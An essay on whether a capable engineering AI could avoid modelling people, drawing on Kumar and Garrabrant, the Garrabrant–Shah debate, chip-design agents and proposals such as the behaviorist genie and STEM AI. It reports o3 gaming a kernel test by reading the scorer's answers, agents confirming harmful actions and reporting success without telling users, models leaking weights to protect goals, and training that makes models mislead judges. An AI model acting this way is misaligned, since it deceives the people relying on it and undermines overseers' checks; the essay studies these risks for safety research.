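# Can a capable AI do engineering work without ever considering human interests?

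## What it would mean for an AI never to consider human interests

Some AI safety researchers have hoped for an AI that surpasses every human engineer but never thinks about people. It would design bridges, computer chips or molecular machines without considering whether the result is good for anyone. People would choose the project and judge the finished design, while the system would reason only about things like loads, voltages and chemical bonds. The idea is part of the study of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, or what is good for people. Much of the idea's appeal is that a system that understood people poorly would be poorly equipped to deceive them.

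A short statement of the wish dates from March 2021. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had circulated a draft essay about language models that already have the potential to outperform some group of people at some task. Cotra's example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of medical text but did not reliably give the best health advice it could. Cotra argued that getting such models to use their full abilities for people would be good practice for supervising models more capable than nearly all humans in nearly all domains, which someone would probably have to do eventually.

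Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, questioned whether that end point is possible. Yudkowsky commented that one wants an AGI (an artificial general intelligence, which can work across many fields) that is "superhuman in engineering domains" but below human level at modelling and manipulating people, adding in parentheses "if such a thing is at all possible". Cotra replied "Fair point" and added in a footnote that it could be "really good" to build a system that is superhuman at certain kinds of engineering but not yet at human level with people, and to use it to reduce the danger from other AI projects, because nobody would then need to work out how to supervise superhuman models of every kind.

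Neither Yudkowsky nor Cotra offered a way to build such an AI. Yudkowsky doubted that it could exist, while Cotra's "not yet" describes a stage that developers might pass through and use. They also discussed AlphaGo Zero, a program that never considers human interests. It plays the board game Go better than any human and learns only from wins and losses. Cotra saw hardly any alignment problem there, since the score captures everything anyone wants from a Go program. Yudkowsky answered that a score nobody can corrupt solves only part of the problem. A tic-tac-toe program soon reaches the best possible play and stops improving, but a system under hard enough pressure to solve a real-world problem, such as designing a bridge or a chip, has no such limit short of extreme superintelligence.

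### Four things the phrase can mean

Both remarks concern how well a system understands and handles people. A system could be very good or very bad at that whether or not it ever considers whom its bridge is for. "Never considering human interests" covers at least four different conditions, and an argument about one often does not hold for another.

A system may lack a human model, which is any internal representation that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or will do. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) distinguishes what people want on reflection from how they judge outcomes, such as by approving of whatever looks good in the time available. Human models capture how people judge. A program that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome has a human model, but it may still be wrong about what would be good for them.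 Having a human model is a matter of degree, because even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the person who set it.

A system may instead lack situational awareness, which is the knowledge that it is an AI, that developers are training or testing it, and who those developers are. This knowledge is narrower than a model of humans. A system could predict commuters' behavior well enough to plan a railway without knowing that a particular team reads its plans and decides whether to retrain it.

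Next, the system doing the work can ask the purpose question, which is whether the work should be done and whom it should serve. A human engineer can go weeks without asking this while knowing well what people are like. Finally, an answer can change what the system does, so that it stops, changes the design or goes back to the customer. The change can also be for the worse. The system might conclude that the work serves people whose aims conflict with its own, and deliberately do it badly.

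### The case of chip design

Chip design shows how these conditions come apart, partly because AI systems of very different kinds have done it. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent at Google to arrange the large blocks of a chip on a grid, one block at a time. The agent's input was a graph of the circuit, some data about it, the block to place next and a map of the permitted cells. Its reward was zero until the last block was down, and then a single number: the negative of a weighted sum of estimated wire length and congestion. For each net *i* (a group of components that must be wired together), the estimate was half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the group:

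HPWL(*i*) = (max *x* − min *x* + 1) + (max *y* − min *y* + 1)

Here *x* and *y* are the grid positions of the net's end points. In under six hours the method produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who needed weeks with the existing tools. People had decided how to weigh congestion against wire length, but the agent received only the resulting number. It had no model of humans in any useful sense, so none of the other conditions could arise.

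That agent could not have turned a page of requirements into a processor. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an agent of the same name, which runs on general-purpose language models, took a 219-word document and produced the finished layout file of a simple working processor in 12 hours, without human help. The document's overall goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it by tracing instructions through the circuit cycle by cycle, wrote the circuit description, compared its behaviour with a reference simulator, and revised the design until the signals arrived in time. The processor ran at 1.48 GHz and scored 3261, about the level of a low-end Intel chip from 2011.

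Language models learn from human writing, so the models inside Design Conductor come with a model of humans, but nothing in the requirements called for using it. The log excerpts that Krishna and colleagues published cover stalls, flushes and forwarding paths, and never who might use the processor or whether anyone should build it. The rest of the logs may include a thought about users, but the job could be done without one. The excerpts also show little situational awareness. One review lists its author as "Design Conductor (Subagent)", which gives a name and a role but nothing about who is watching.

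An agent that doesn't ask what a processor is for may design a worse one. The document required the processor to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without that requirement, the agent sometimes produced a design that was much worse at handling branches in a program. An engineer who had asked what the processor was for might have guessed that nobody would want that. But Krishna and colleagues also found the models weak at the architectural reasoning that human designers learn through experience, so the lapse may have had nothing to do with whether the agent considered the processor's purpose. Their remedy was to write tight, measurable specifications, which means that people decide beforehand what the chip should be good at.

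The same division of labour appears in more ambitious work. In November 2026 a startup announced Frostbite, a processor architecture that AI agents had designed from scratch. According to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core in tests before manufacture, and 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that the agents had not tuned for. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), humans chose what the chip should be good at by selecting 25 test programs, and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them.

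Even so, current agents are not excellent at every kind of chip design. On *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for designing AI accelerators, the best models, Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, score about 25 out of 100. The score is the share of attempts that yield a correct design, multiplied by the share that make an already correct design at least 5% faster with almost no extra circuitry. An agent that succeeded half the time at each would score 25.

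### Asking without being moved

Suppose Verkor, the company behind Design Conductor, required the agent to begin by writing a paragraph on whom the processor will serve and whether it should exist. The language models would surely write a sensible paragraph. But unless something made the later steps depend on it, the agent would then return to its timing reports and produce the same layout.

That case is imaginary, but researchers have measured the same gap in other work. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on tasks where the harm became visible only when the agent combined facts from different screens, such as something about a person in an email and a form to confirm on a website. Each harmful task had a nearly identical harmless twin. When asked whether anything should stop the confirmation, models that reasoned in writing before acting answered "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful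 tasks and only 9–15% of the twins, so they could tell the two apart. They confirmed the harmful actions anyway. One wrote "This is a potential safety issue", confirmed, and reported success without telling the user about the issue.

An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions, so a sentence about safety may have played no part in the decision. Some apparent indifference may also be closer to forgetting. In another comparison, agents answered "stop" on 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the record in front of them, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. They answered "stop" on only 2–14% when they had read the same fact several screens earlier.

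Forgetting cannot explain an older result from technical work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, o3 instead wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and switched off the mechanism that made the timing accurate. When METR asked whether this plan matched what the user intended, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On a related task, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably tell. The testers also asked o3 about the user's intention after the fact, so the case shows that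 o3 could tell what the user wanted but did not act on it, and is weaker evidence about whether o3 would have raised the matter unasked.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a "knowing–doing gap" between how well models judge a situation and how they behave in it. Given this gap, an AI that thinks about people may not be any kinder to them. And an AI that does harmless engineering today may be harmless because of the tasks it gets, which don't require it to use what it knows about people.

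### How training and goals enter the question

That unused knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Text about circuit design is mixed with text about people, so the model learns about both. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that, after the first Design Conductor, some in the industry suspected that openly published processor designs in the pretraining data had made the job easier. The new version spent about 80 hours on a more unusual chip, an accelerator for running AI models. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can make a model better at engineering or more polite, but it starts from everything the model has already learned.

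A system could also come to deal with people because they affect its goal. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Verkor stopped Design Conductor after a certain amount of computation. A longer run might have raised the CoreMark score, so an agent that cared only about the score would have had a reason to keep Verkor from stopping it, though nothing suggests that Design Conductor tried to.

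Language models sometimes protect a goal when an experimenter lays out the choice. In one scenario from *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), the prompt presented leaking a company's secret model weights as the only way to preserve the assigned objective. The model chose to leak them in 24 of 30 runs, and its next action matched its choice every time. Because the prompt named the harmful option and described the setting as a fictional sandbox, the result shows what the model chooses from a few listed options, not whether it would think of the leak by itself.

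Reflection is a system's examination of its own aims and methods, which may change them. An engineer who asks why the last three designs failed is reflecting on method, and a capable AI would presumably need to do the same. The worry is that the AI would also examine its aims. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) describes the view of Soares, a MIRI researcher, that training an AI to do important scientific research would be dangerous by default. In that discussion, working out what one "really wants" counts as a kind of convergent instrumental subgoal, which becomes dangerous when nobody has a specific reason to expect the AI's answer to suit people.

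Current systems only partly support this worry. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* rates most current language models as "pretty well aligned", although its author remains very worried about future ones. If the worry is right, someone has to do a great deal of alignment research, and an engineering AI would be a natural choice for that work. But alignment is the one engineering task whose specification is about what people intend and what is good for them, and such an AI is supposed to ignore both.

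## The case for an engineering AI that does not model people

*Thoughts on Human Models* makes the main case for an engineering AI that does not model people, even though ignorance of people looks like a handicap in alignment research and most other engineering. Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at MIRI, wrote it in early 2019. Nearly every practical proposal for a safe AGI that they knew of centred on a human model. People find it very hard to write down what they value, so the proposals let the AI learn it from what people say, choose or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that this learning creates dangers of its own, and that hardly anyone was doing practical work on an AGI that could manage without it. The danger they put first, and the one that matters most for an engineering AI, is that people may lose the ability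 to check the system's work.

### The transit audit

Suppose developers have built an AGI and want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. They know the risks and are fairly confident, though not certain, that they have dealt with them. They test the system in a sandbox, cut off from the outside world, using data about a made-up city and then about odder ones to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. Each time it produces a sensible-looking plan, supported by arguments and statistics. Should they let it plan the real city, and then build what it proposes?

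Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the plan more readily if the system had no human model. Such a system knows about trains, tunnels and timetables, so if its plan looks good, that is probably because the plan is good. A system that also knows what people approve of can shape the plan to suit the reviewers. If a bad plan that looks good is easier to produce than a good plan, the reviewers should expect this system to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, and whose score then measures skill at tests rather than knowledge of the subject. They also argue that a human model raises the mutual information (how much you can learn about one thing from another) between the system's output and the reviewers' judgement, which makes the audit less independent.

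They give no figures, so the ones that follow are invented. Let *g* be the share of the system's designs that are good, *p* the share of good designs that reviewers pass, and *f* the share of flawed designs that they pass. The chance that a passed design is good is then

*g* × *p* / (*g* × *p* + (1 − *g*) × *f*)

Suppose 20% of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 designs, 18 good ones and 8 flawed ones pass, so 69% of passed designs are good. If modeling people makes the AI's flawed designs more convincing, so that reviewers pass 60% of them, then 48 flawed designs pass with the same 18 good ones, and the figure falls to 27%. But modeling people may also help the AI design what they need. If that raises the share of good designs to 60%, then 54 good designs and 24 flawed ones pass, and the figure returns to 69%.

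| Invented case | Designs that are good | Flawed designs that pass | All designs that pass | Passed designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 20% | 10% | 26% | 69% |
| Human model makes flaws convincing | 20% | 60% | 66% | 27% |
| Human model also improves the designs | 60% | 60% | 78% | 69% |

The recovery is exact because two factors of six cancel. A pass multiplies the odds that a design is good by *p*/*f*. Convincing flaws cut that ratio from 9 to 1.5, and better designs raise the starting odds from 1:4 to 3:2. So, with *p* fixed, Kumar and Garrabrant's argument holds when a human model raises the pass rate of flawed designs by a larger factor than it raises the starting odds. That condition probably holds for a bridge or a chip, where insight into people adds little to the quality of the work. It is less likely to hold for a transit system, whose quality depends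 in large part on how well it suits its riders.

The two 69% figures don't deserve equal trust. Without a human model, the audit raises the developers' confidence from 20% to 69%. With a model that also improves the designs, the audit raises it only from 60% to 69%, and the rest depends on the belief that most of the designs were good to begin with, which is what the developers were unsure of. The pass rate won't help them much, because reviewers would think things were going well whether they passed 66% of designs or 78%.

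*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the pass rate of flawed work can rise after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Judges had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long text was correct. Training with one reward raised the share of wrong answers that judges accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, and training with another raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's share of correct answers barely changed.

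In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, instead of having people provide the reward. They did this because judges in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that were harder to read and still passed the judges' own tests. The share of wrong programs that judges accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

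Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, so the direction of the effect is still plausible, but these results are not a reliable measure of its size.

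The programming experiment also bears on a problem that Kumar and Garrabrant concede. Developers who reject a strange design will usually fix the system and try again, so over many rounds they will tend to keep the versions whose flaws they fail to notice, even if no version has any information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weak because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval throughout its search for a design. But training on approval, or on a stand-in for it, applies the same pressure at every training step. If reviewers' verdicts were also an engineering AI's reward, it would lose much of the advantage of not modelling them.

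### Sign errors, threats and simulated minds

Kumar and Garrabrant also consider programming mistakes. Suppose developers want an AI to solve one limited task, but a bug makes it pursue an objective without limit and with the sign reversed, so that it minimizes what it should maximize. An AI whose objective concerns abstract puzzles may still kill people, but only as a side effect, whereas one whose objective is what people want will work towards whatever they want least.

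While OpenAI researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the text close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. A model with no information about what people dislike could not have failed in this way.

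Yudkowsky had worked out a more extreme version of the argument in *hyperexistential separation*, whose title refers to outcomes worse than death. An AI that contains a full description of what people value also contains the information needed to find the worst possible outcome by their standards, and a single sign error could make it pursue that outcome. Yudkowsky considers making the AI rate some harmless thing as even worse, such as a sheet of paper with a certain string of characters on it, so that a sign error would make it fill the universe with paper. But the AI would notice that nobody has any reason to make such a sheet except that the AI rates it so badly, and it would leave that rating out of any successor it built. Yudkowsky would prefer that an early AGI never represent the whole of human values. People who label outcomes for it can give death and fates worse than death the same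 "bad" label, so that the system never learns to tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Someone who wants a concession from an AI that cares about people can threaten to hurt people, but that threat gives them no leverage over an AI whose objective leaves people out. This would be a poor kind of safety in an AI that runs a country, because it comes from giving human welfare no weight. An AI that designs chips and makes no decisions about anyone's welfare gives up much less by ignoring it.

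Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a misbehaving system could much more easily break into a secure network, hide its activity and persuade its operators if it could predict which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. This claim is too broad as stated, because a program that forecasts how many passengers will board at each stop models people a little but would need a great many changes to become a manipulator. Garrabrant later gave a better account of what "close" means here.

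Two further worries depend on how detailed the human models are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of minds that exist inside a computation. If a transit-planning AI tested evacuation routes on passengers simulated in enough detail to feel panic, the test itself would harm them. The other worry is that modelling people could produce unexpected agents. To predict a goal-directed person's behaviour, a system may search through possible reasoners for one that behaves like that person, and it could end up running a reasoner with aims of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think human modelling adds only a little to this last risk.

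The arguments about a sign error over human values, or a threat against those values, apply only to an AI whose objective refers to people. The language models that now design chips know a great deal about people, but the objective their users give them is a benchmark score. For that work, the relevant arguments are those about audits and manipulation, which require only that the AI know about people and be under some pressure to use that knowledge.

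### Harm that nobody thought to exclude

*Thoughts on Human Models* also gives reasons why a system without human models may be hard to build or not worth having. Even if the system could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, giving everyone or a few people access to it would not obviously lead to a future that anybody wants. Another reason is that any task carries some information about people, and experimenters have since tried to measure this information. A planner, for example, can hardly design a transit system without some idea of its passengers. Human models may also be the best way to achieve high performance. If developers copy parts of human thinking because those parts work, the system may also acquire information about human preferences in a form that is hard to separate out.

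The most serious difficulty for engineering is specification, because people who write down an objective usually leave out things they care about. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a city asks for a network that carries 400,000 passengers a day, with an average journey under 35 minutes, at the lowest possible cost. A system that never considers human interests might skip a hillside district of 9,000 residents because serving it would lengthen the average journey. It might build stations without lifts, have the doors close after eight seconds, and schedule the loudest track work at night beside the hospital. All of this would meet the request, and the system would not have deceived anyone or misread the brief. A human engineer would have avoided most of these problems without being told to, because they know what a transit system is for.

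Singling out one plan among a million takes about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and there are vastly more than a million possible transit networks. If the system knows nothing about what people want, the people who write the brief must supply all the information that separates acceptable networks from unacceptable ones.

An advocate of the engineering AI could answer that the audit will catch the omissions, because these flaws were not selected to escape notice. A reviewer who looks at the station drawings will see that there are no lifts. I think this answer works for the lifts but fails for much of the rest. The reviewers are often the people who wrote the brief, or people much like them, so a harm that did not occur to them when writing the brief may well not occur to them when reviewing the plan. In the invented example, reviewers passed only 10% of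 flawed designs from a system without a human model. If most flaws were unforeseen and reviewers missed 60% of them, a passed design would be good only 27% of the time, even without deception.

Modeling people does not solve this problem by itself, because a system can know that a request differs from what was intended and exploit the gap anyway, as o3 did when it cheated on the kernel task. A system can also fill such gaps without considering the full purpose of a project. For example, a planner could work out that passengers need lifts without considering whether the city needs the railway.

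Kumar and Garrabrant ask that people, or systems that don't model people, turn useful tasks into ones whose specifications no longer depend on people. Chip layout shows that this can work. Google's placement agent needed only a formula for wire length and congestion, because engineers already knew which measurable quantities indicate a good layout. City planners have no such formula. Removing people from the specification has the fewest drawbacks in fields where people already know how to measure what they want, but an engineering AI also takes over the least thinking from people in those fields.

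Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that developers should do human modelling very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. As the invented audit figures show, a system that understands people just well enough to make its flaws convincing, but not well enough to improve its designs, is worse than one that models people very well or not at all.

### What Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about

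On 28 February 2021, Garrabrant discussed this with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind who had criticised the essay. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By the time they spoke, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed to one that was not in the essay.

The new reason is about what an overseer can see. Garrabrant guessed that after 20 years of serious work, researchers might be able to look inside a highly capable system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system models people to manipulate them or for a legitimate purpose. He now called modelling and manipulation "close" mainly because an overseer could not tell them apart, rather than because one might lead to the other. If he is right, overseers might one day be able to enforce a rule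 against thinking about people at all, but they could not enforce a rule against manipulation.

No tool yet exists to keep an AI from thinking about humans. Garrabrant compared what he wanted to a way of making credit scoring fairer. Developers check whether they can predict an applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring network, then train the network until they can't. He wanted a "much better" version of this for thoughts about humans. Ordinary mutual information is too hard to compute for this purpose, and he hoped for a related concept that he said nobody had invented yet.

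Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it gets harder as a task comes closer to manipulation. He suggested a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. His main claim was that a system's place on this scale depends mostly on its task, rather than on the source of the feedback in training. On this view, an AI trained to do physics will mostly learn physics, and an AI trained to do marketing will learn about people regardless of how it is trained.

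Much of the conversation was about whether this claim holds for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In IDA, people with AI assistants break hard problems into easier ones, and a new model learns from how they do it and becomes the assistant for the next round. Garrabrant pointed out that the people in IDA oversee how the system reasons as well as its answers. Even if the problem is a differential equation, their sense of what counts as sound reasoning is human, and they can't write it down as a neutral rule. A system that learns from their judgements therefore learns about them. Shah accepted this and later said he had not appreciated it before. Using numbers he described as made up, he guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics AI by ten, but add only about 1% in a sales AI.

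If developers judge only a system's results, it can learn less about them and their final audit stays more independent, but nobody has guided the reasoning that led to those results. Garrabrant granted that such a system would have to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and might end up thinking in alien ways that are hard to understand. Shah thought it "really rough" to give no feedback on the process. Garrabrant would not say which risk was greater. He argued that the risks differ in kind, so researchers should try to reduce both, and that far fewer people were working on AI without human models.

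Modelling people can also improve oversight. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour to interpret their feedback better. Suppose reviewers approve a transit plan because they wrongly believe that its tunnels avoid the flood plain. Training that accounts for this belief need not treat their approval as support for building in the flood plain. However, Garrabrant's worry fully applies here, because a deceptive planner could use a model of what the reviewers have failed to notice to mislead them.

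Shah's other objection concerned very capable systems. He mostly accepted that an AI that knows little about people is safer while it is only somewhat smarter than they are, because it would need some understanding of people to betray them successfully. But among far more capable systems, he found the engineering AI more frightening than one that had learned from people all along. If the engineering AI has goals, it may seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including the people in it. It could learn about them quickly and then turn on them. The other AI might at least have picked up the aim of helping people.

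Garrabrant did not dispute this. He wanted to use the engineering AI only for a while, to build something that would let people solve the rest of the problem. His example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a computer, invent a way to scan brains, and run an enormous hierarchy of simulated people who consult one another. Human values would enter at that stage, through the simulated people. The plan shows how far he was willing to go to keep values out of the early system, but it would also deliberately create the simulated minds that were a concern in the 2019 essay.

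Donald Hobson, an audience member, raised the specification problem by asking about an AI told to put two strawberries on a plate. He suggested that IDA gets the strawberries onto the plate without destroying the world because of the unspoken values of the people inside the process. Garrabrant partly agreed, but said that those people supply only the basics and that the real human values come from whoever uses the system. For a physics problem, he thought IDA should work about as well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the humans. The aliens would not need to know much about human society, but they would need to be well-intentioned, so some part of the process would still have to care whether the answer does harm.

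Despite their different positions, Shah and Garrabrant agreed on several points. According to Shah, both thought that an AI without human models was unlikely to work as a plan. Garrabrant gave only a "small but non-negligible" probability that such systems could save the world. Both accepted that superhuman technical work without human models is possible in some fields, and Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Shah would have bet against training good general scientific reasoning without human models, because learning it from people is much easier. They also agreed that a system kept from thinking about people should probably be kept from thinking about agents of any kind. Another participant observed that an AI could attack whoever runs its sandbox even if it knew only that some agent was there.

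They disagreed about the alternative. Shah thought that human oversight of an AI's reasoning would probably work well enough to cut the risk substantially, and rated IDA more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as the engineering AI. Garrabrant doubted every proposed plan and wanted more plans. Their disagreement depends on how well people will learn to oversee the reasoning of systems smarter than themselves, and neither had evidence that could settle that question.

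Shah has turned out to be right on one smaller point. Garrabrant had suggested that without any safety researchers, the field would have drifted towards systems that just solve problems, much like the ones he was recommending. Shah replied that developers would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant conceded the point. The language models that now design a processor from a page of requirements learned from human writing. Anyone who wants an AI engineer of comparable range that does not model people will have to deliberately exclude people from its thinking.

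## Designs meant to keep people out of the system's thinking

Researchers have outlined several designs meant to keep an AI system from thinking about people. Some restrict what the system may think about, others restrict what it learns from, and one makes it stop when it encounters something unfamiliar. Nobody has built a superhuman AI engineer in any of these ways, so the arguments are about what developers would have to get right and how much useful work the system could still do.

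### The behaviorist genie

The most direct method is to forbid the thoughts themselves. Yudkowsky describes a version of this in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited orders rather than pursuing long-term goals on its own. A behaviorist genie may model minds only in ways that its developers have whitelisted, meaning explicitly approved. The rule covers how it models its programmers, other AIs and, to some extent, itself. The genie can still model the material world freely, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that such a system might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

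An approved model might treat passengers as points that reach a platform at a certain rate and walk at a certain speed. The genie could use it to decide how wide a staircase should be, but not to work out which argument would persuade the city council.

In one of the two genie designs Arbital describes, the genie detects when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and hands it to an approved model. It has to detect this every time, even when people only partly affect what it is modelling. Much of engineering involves such things, including steel prices, rush-hour loads on bridges and the locations of buried water mains. A ban on modelling distant alien civilisations would be much easier to follow, because nobody has seen any and leaving them out wouldn't make the genie's other models less accurate.

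To avoid mind crime, this genie would also need a test for whether a computation is a person. The test must have no loopholes but still allow enough harmless computations for the genie to do its work. If the genie can rewrite itself, each new version must keep the ban. But a genie that realises that understanding passengers would help it design better stations has a reason to drop the ban.

The other way is to build an AI that doesn't improve itself and uses only algorithms its developers know. It would be bad at modelling people because nobody gave it the means to do so. The developers would then only have to stop it from creating models of people somewhere else, such as in a program it writes. Human monitors would approve each new subject before the system could think about it. Arbital warns that this takes a lot of vigilance, especially if the system proposes a new way of modelling humans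 every second and somebody has to check each one by hand.

At that rate, monitors would face 86,400 requests a day. If each check takes five minutes, 300 people must be checking at any moment, which requires a staff of about 1,260 working 40-hour weeks. If they wrongly approve one request in 10,000, they let through about nine models of people a day. The monitored version is therefore practical only for a system that rarely asks. A system that asks constantly is probably under some pressure to think about people, and that pressure should itself worry the monitors.

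A sceptical commenter beneath the article makes a similar point, arguing that if a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is "deeply wrong" with it and will cause trouble somehow. Arbital partly agrees, predicting that developers of a behaviorist genie would still have to solve most of the problem of corrigibility, which is getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown. The ban is supposed to make that problem easier, but the commenter doubts that it helps much.

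The ban also rules out some obvious ways of teaching the genie what its orders mean. In an exchange under Arbital's article on task-directed AI, Paul Christiano argued that a system can't really carry out instructions unless it can predict its user well. To follow an order to do no harm, for instance, it would have to predict what the user would call a harm. The reply was that a genie could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. It would try not to affect anything needlessly, and would tell its user about any large effects it expected.

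That answer works for burritos and for much construction work, where the harm is a change, but it works much less well for harms of omission. When a planner leaves a hillside district without a station, nothing changes for the people who live there, so a genie that reports only the large effects of its plan would have nothing to report. Christiano also objected that human effort could grow exponentially if the genie has to consult people on every medium-term or long-term decision and those people need AI help that also requires human decisions.

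### One subject at a time

Yudkowsky later returned to the idea in a work of fiction, which includes a list of principles for a limited AI that people might have to build in a hurry. The principle he calls "behaviorism" repeats the genie's rule that the system should not model other minds in accurate detail. He adds a reason that has little to do with the system's operators. Without this rule, an AI that thinks about minds in general might come to suspect that hostile aliens are simulating it, and might shape its work to please them.

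Under a different principle, "domaining", the system should learn only what its task requires and should conduct most of its searches within one subject at a time. While it designs the head of a molecular manipulator, for example, it should not be reasoning about its operators. It can still have a simple model of the operators for understanding instructions, as long as its search for a design can't draw on that model. Domaining is aimed at Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that a system would use what it knows of its reviewers throughout its search for a design.

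Yudkowsky gives no mechanism for domaining. A language model stores its knowledge of circuits and its knowledge of people in the same network, and developers cannot turn off just one of them. Some problems also require both kinds of knowledge. For example, how long a train door should stay open depends on the motor and on how fast an old man with a suitcase can move. Under domaining, somebody has to specify the time he needs, say 20 seconds, before the search begins.

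Another principle on the list could help with that by letting the parts of the system that run yes-or-no safety checks consider more than the parts that search for solutions, provided that the results only raise warnings and never steer the search. For example, one part would design a door that works today, and another would check whether the design has any large effects over the next year. As with repeated audits, the arrangement weakens if developers rerun the search until the warnings stop.

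Yudkowsky also considers the opposite approach, an AI that understands in general what its operators would want from a safe system and fills in whatever they forgot. The engineers in his story think this is too hard to define for a rushed project. They would accept an AI that misses some of their wishes in exchange for rules they can check.

### STEM AI and the models it could build

Both of Yudkowsky's designs restrict a system that might otherwise think about anything. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a design that starts by restricting the training data to abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers also use transparency tools, which let people inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it isn't thinking about anything else. The restricted data gives the model little information about people,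 and the tools are meant to detect anything it infers about them anyway.

Hubinger, who was then at MIRI, doesn't expect the training objective to make STEM AI safe, because the best possible solver of STEM problems would probably pursue convergent instrumental subgoals that conflict with people. The hope is that a model confined to its sandbox never considers such subgoals.

Hubinger objects that a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. Suppose a city asks a STEM AI for the best controller for its traffic lights. The AI knows the mathematics of learning algorithms but nothing about drivers. It designs a program that learns from traffic, and within a month of being installed, the program has learned when people leave for work, which of them run red lights and what makes them turn back. The transparency tools would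 have found nothing wrong with the AI's own thinking. Extending a safety guarantee from a model to the models it produces is a general problem in alignment, and Hubinger considers it especially bad here.

He sees two possible remedies. The first is to allow no mesa-optimization, his term for a trained model running its own search for whatever best achieves some goal. Developers would use transparency tools to look for any such search and halt if they found one. The model could predict but not plan, so it would have no goal to pursue by building another model.

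It is unclear whether anyone can draw this line. Hubinger points out that a model is probably already running a search if it can answer questions like "what is the best action for agent *A* in state *x*?" Engineers often ask such questions, such as which beam is the lightest that will carry a certain load. A model that only predicts could tell them whether a particular beam would hold, but they would have to propose the beams themselves or write a simple program to do it. That would still be valuable, but the model would not be doing the inventive part of engineering. The tools also have to detect search early, because a model that began to search and learned to hide it before anyone noticed would defeat the check.

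The second remedy lets the model search but requires every search to be myopic, meaning that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences. A myopic layout program would produce whatever layout scores best on wire length, regardless of what happens when the layout is used. It would therefore have no reason to insert a program that serves some later purpose. Hubinger also thinks that people may find it easier to verify that a model is myopic than to catch it deceiving them.

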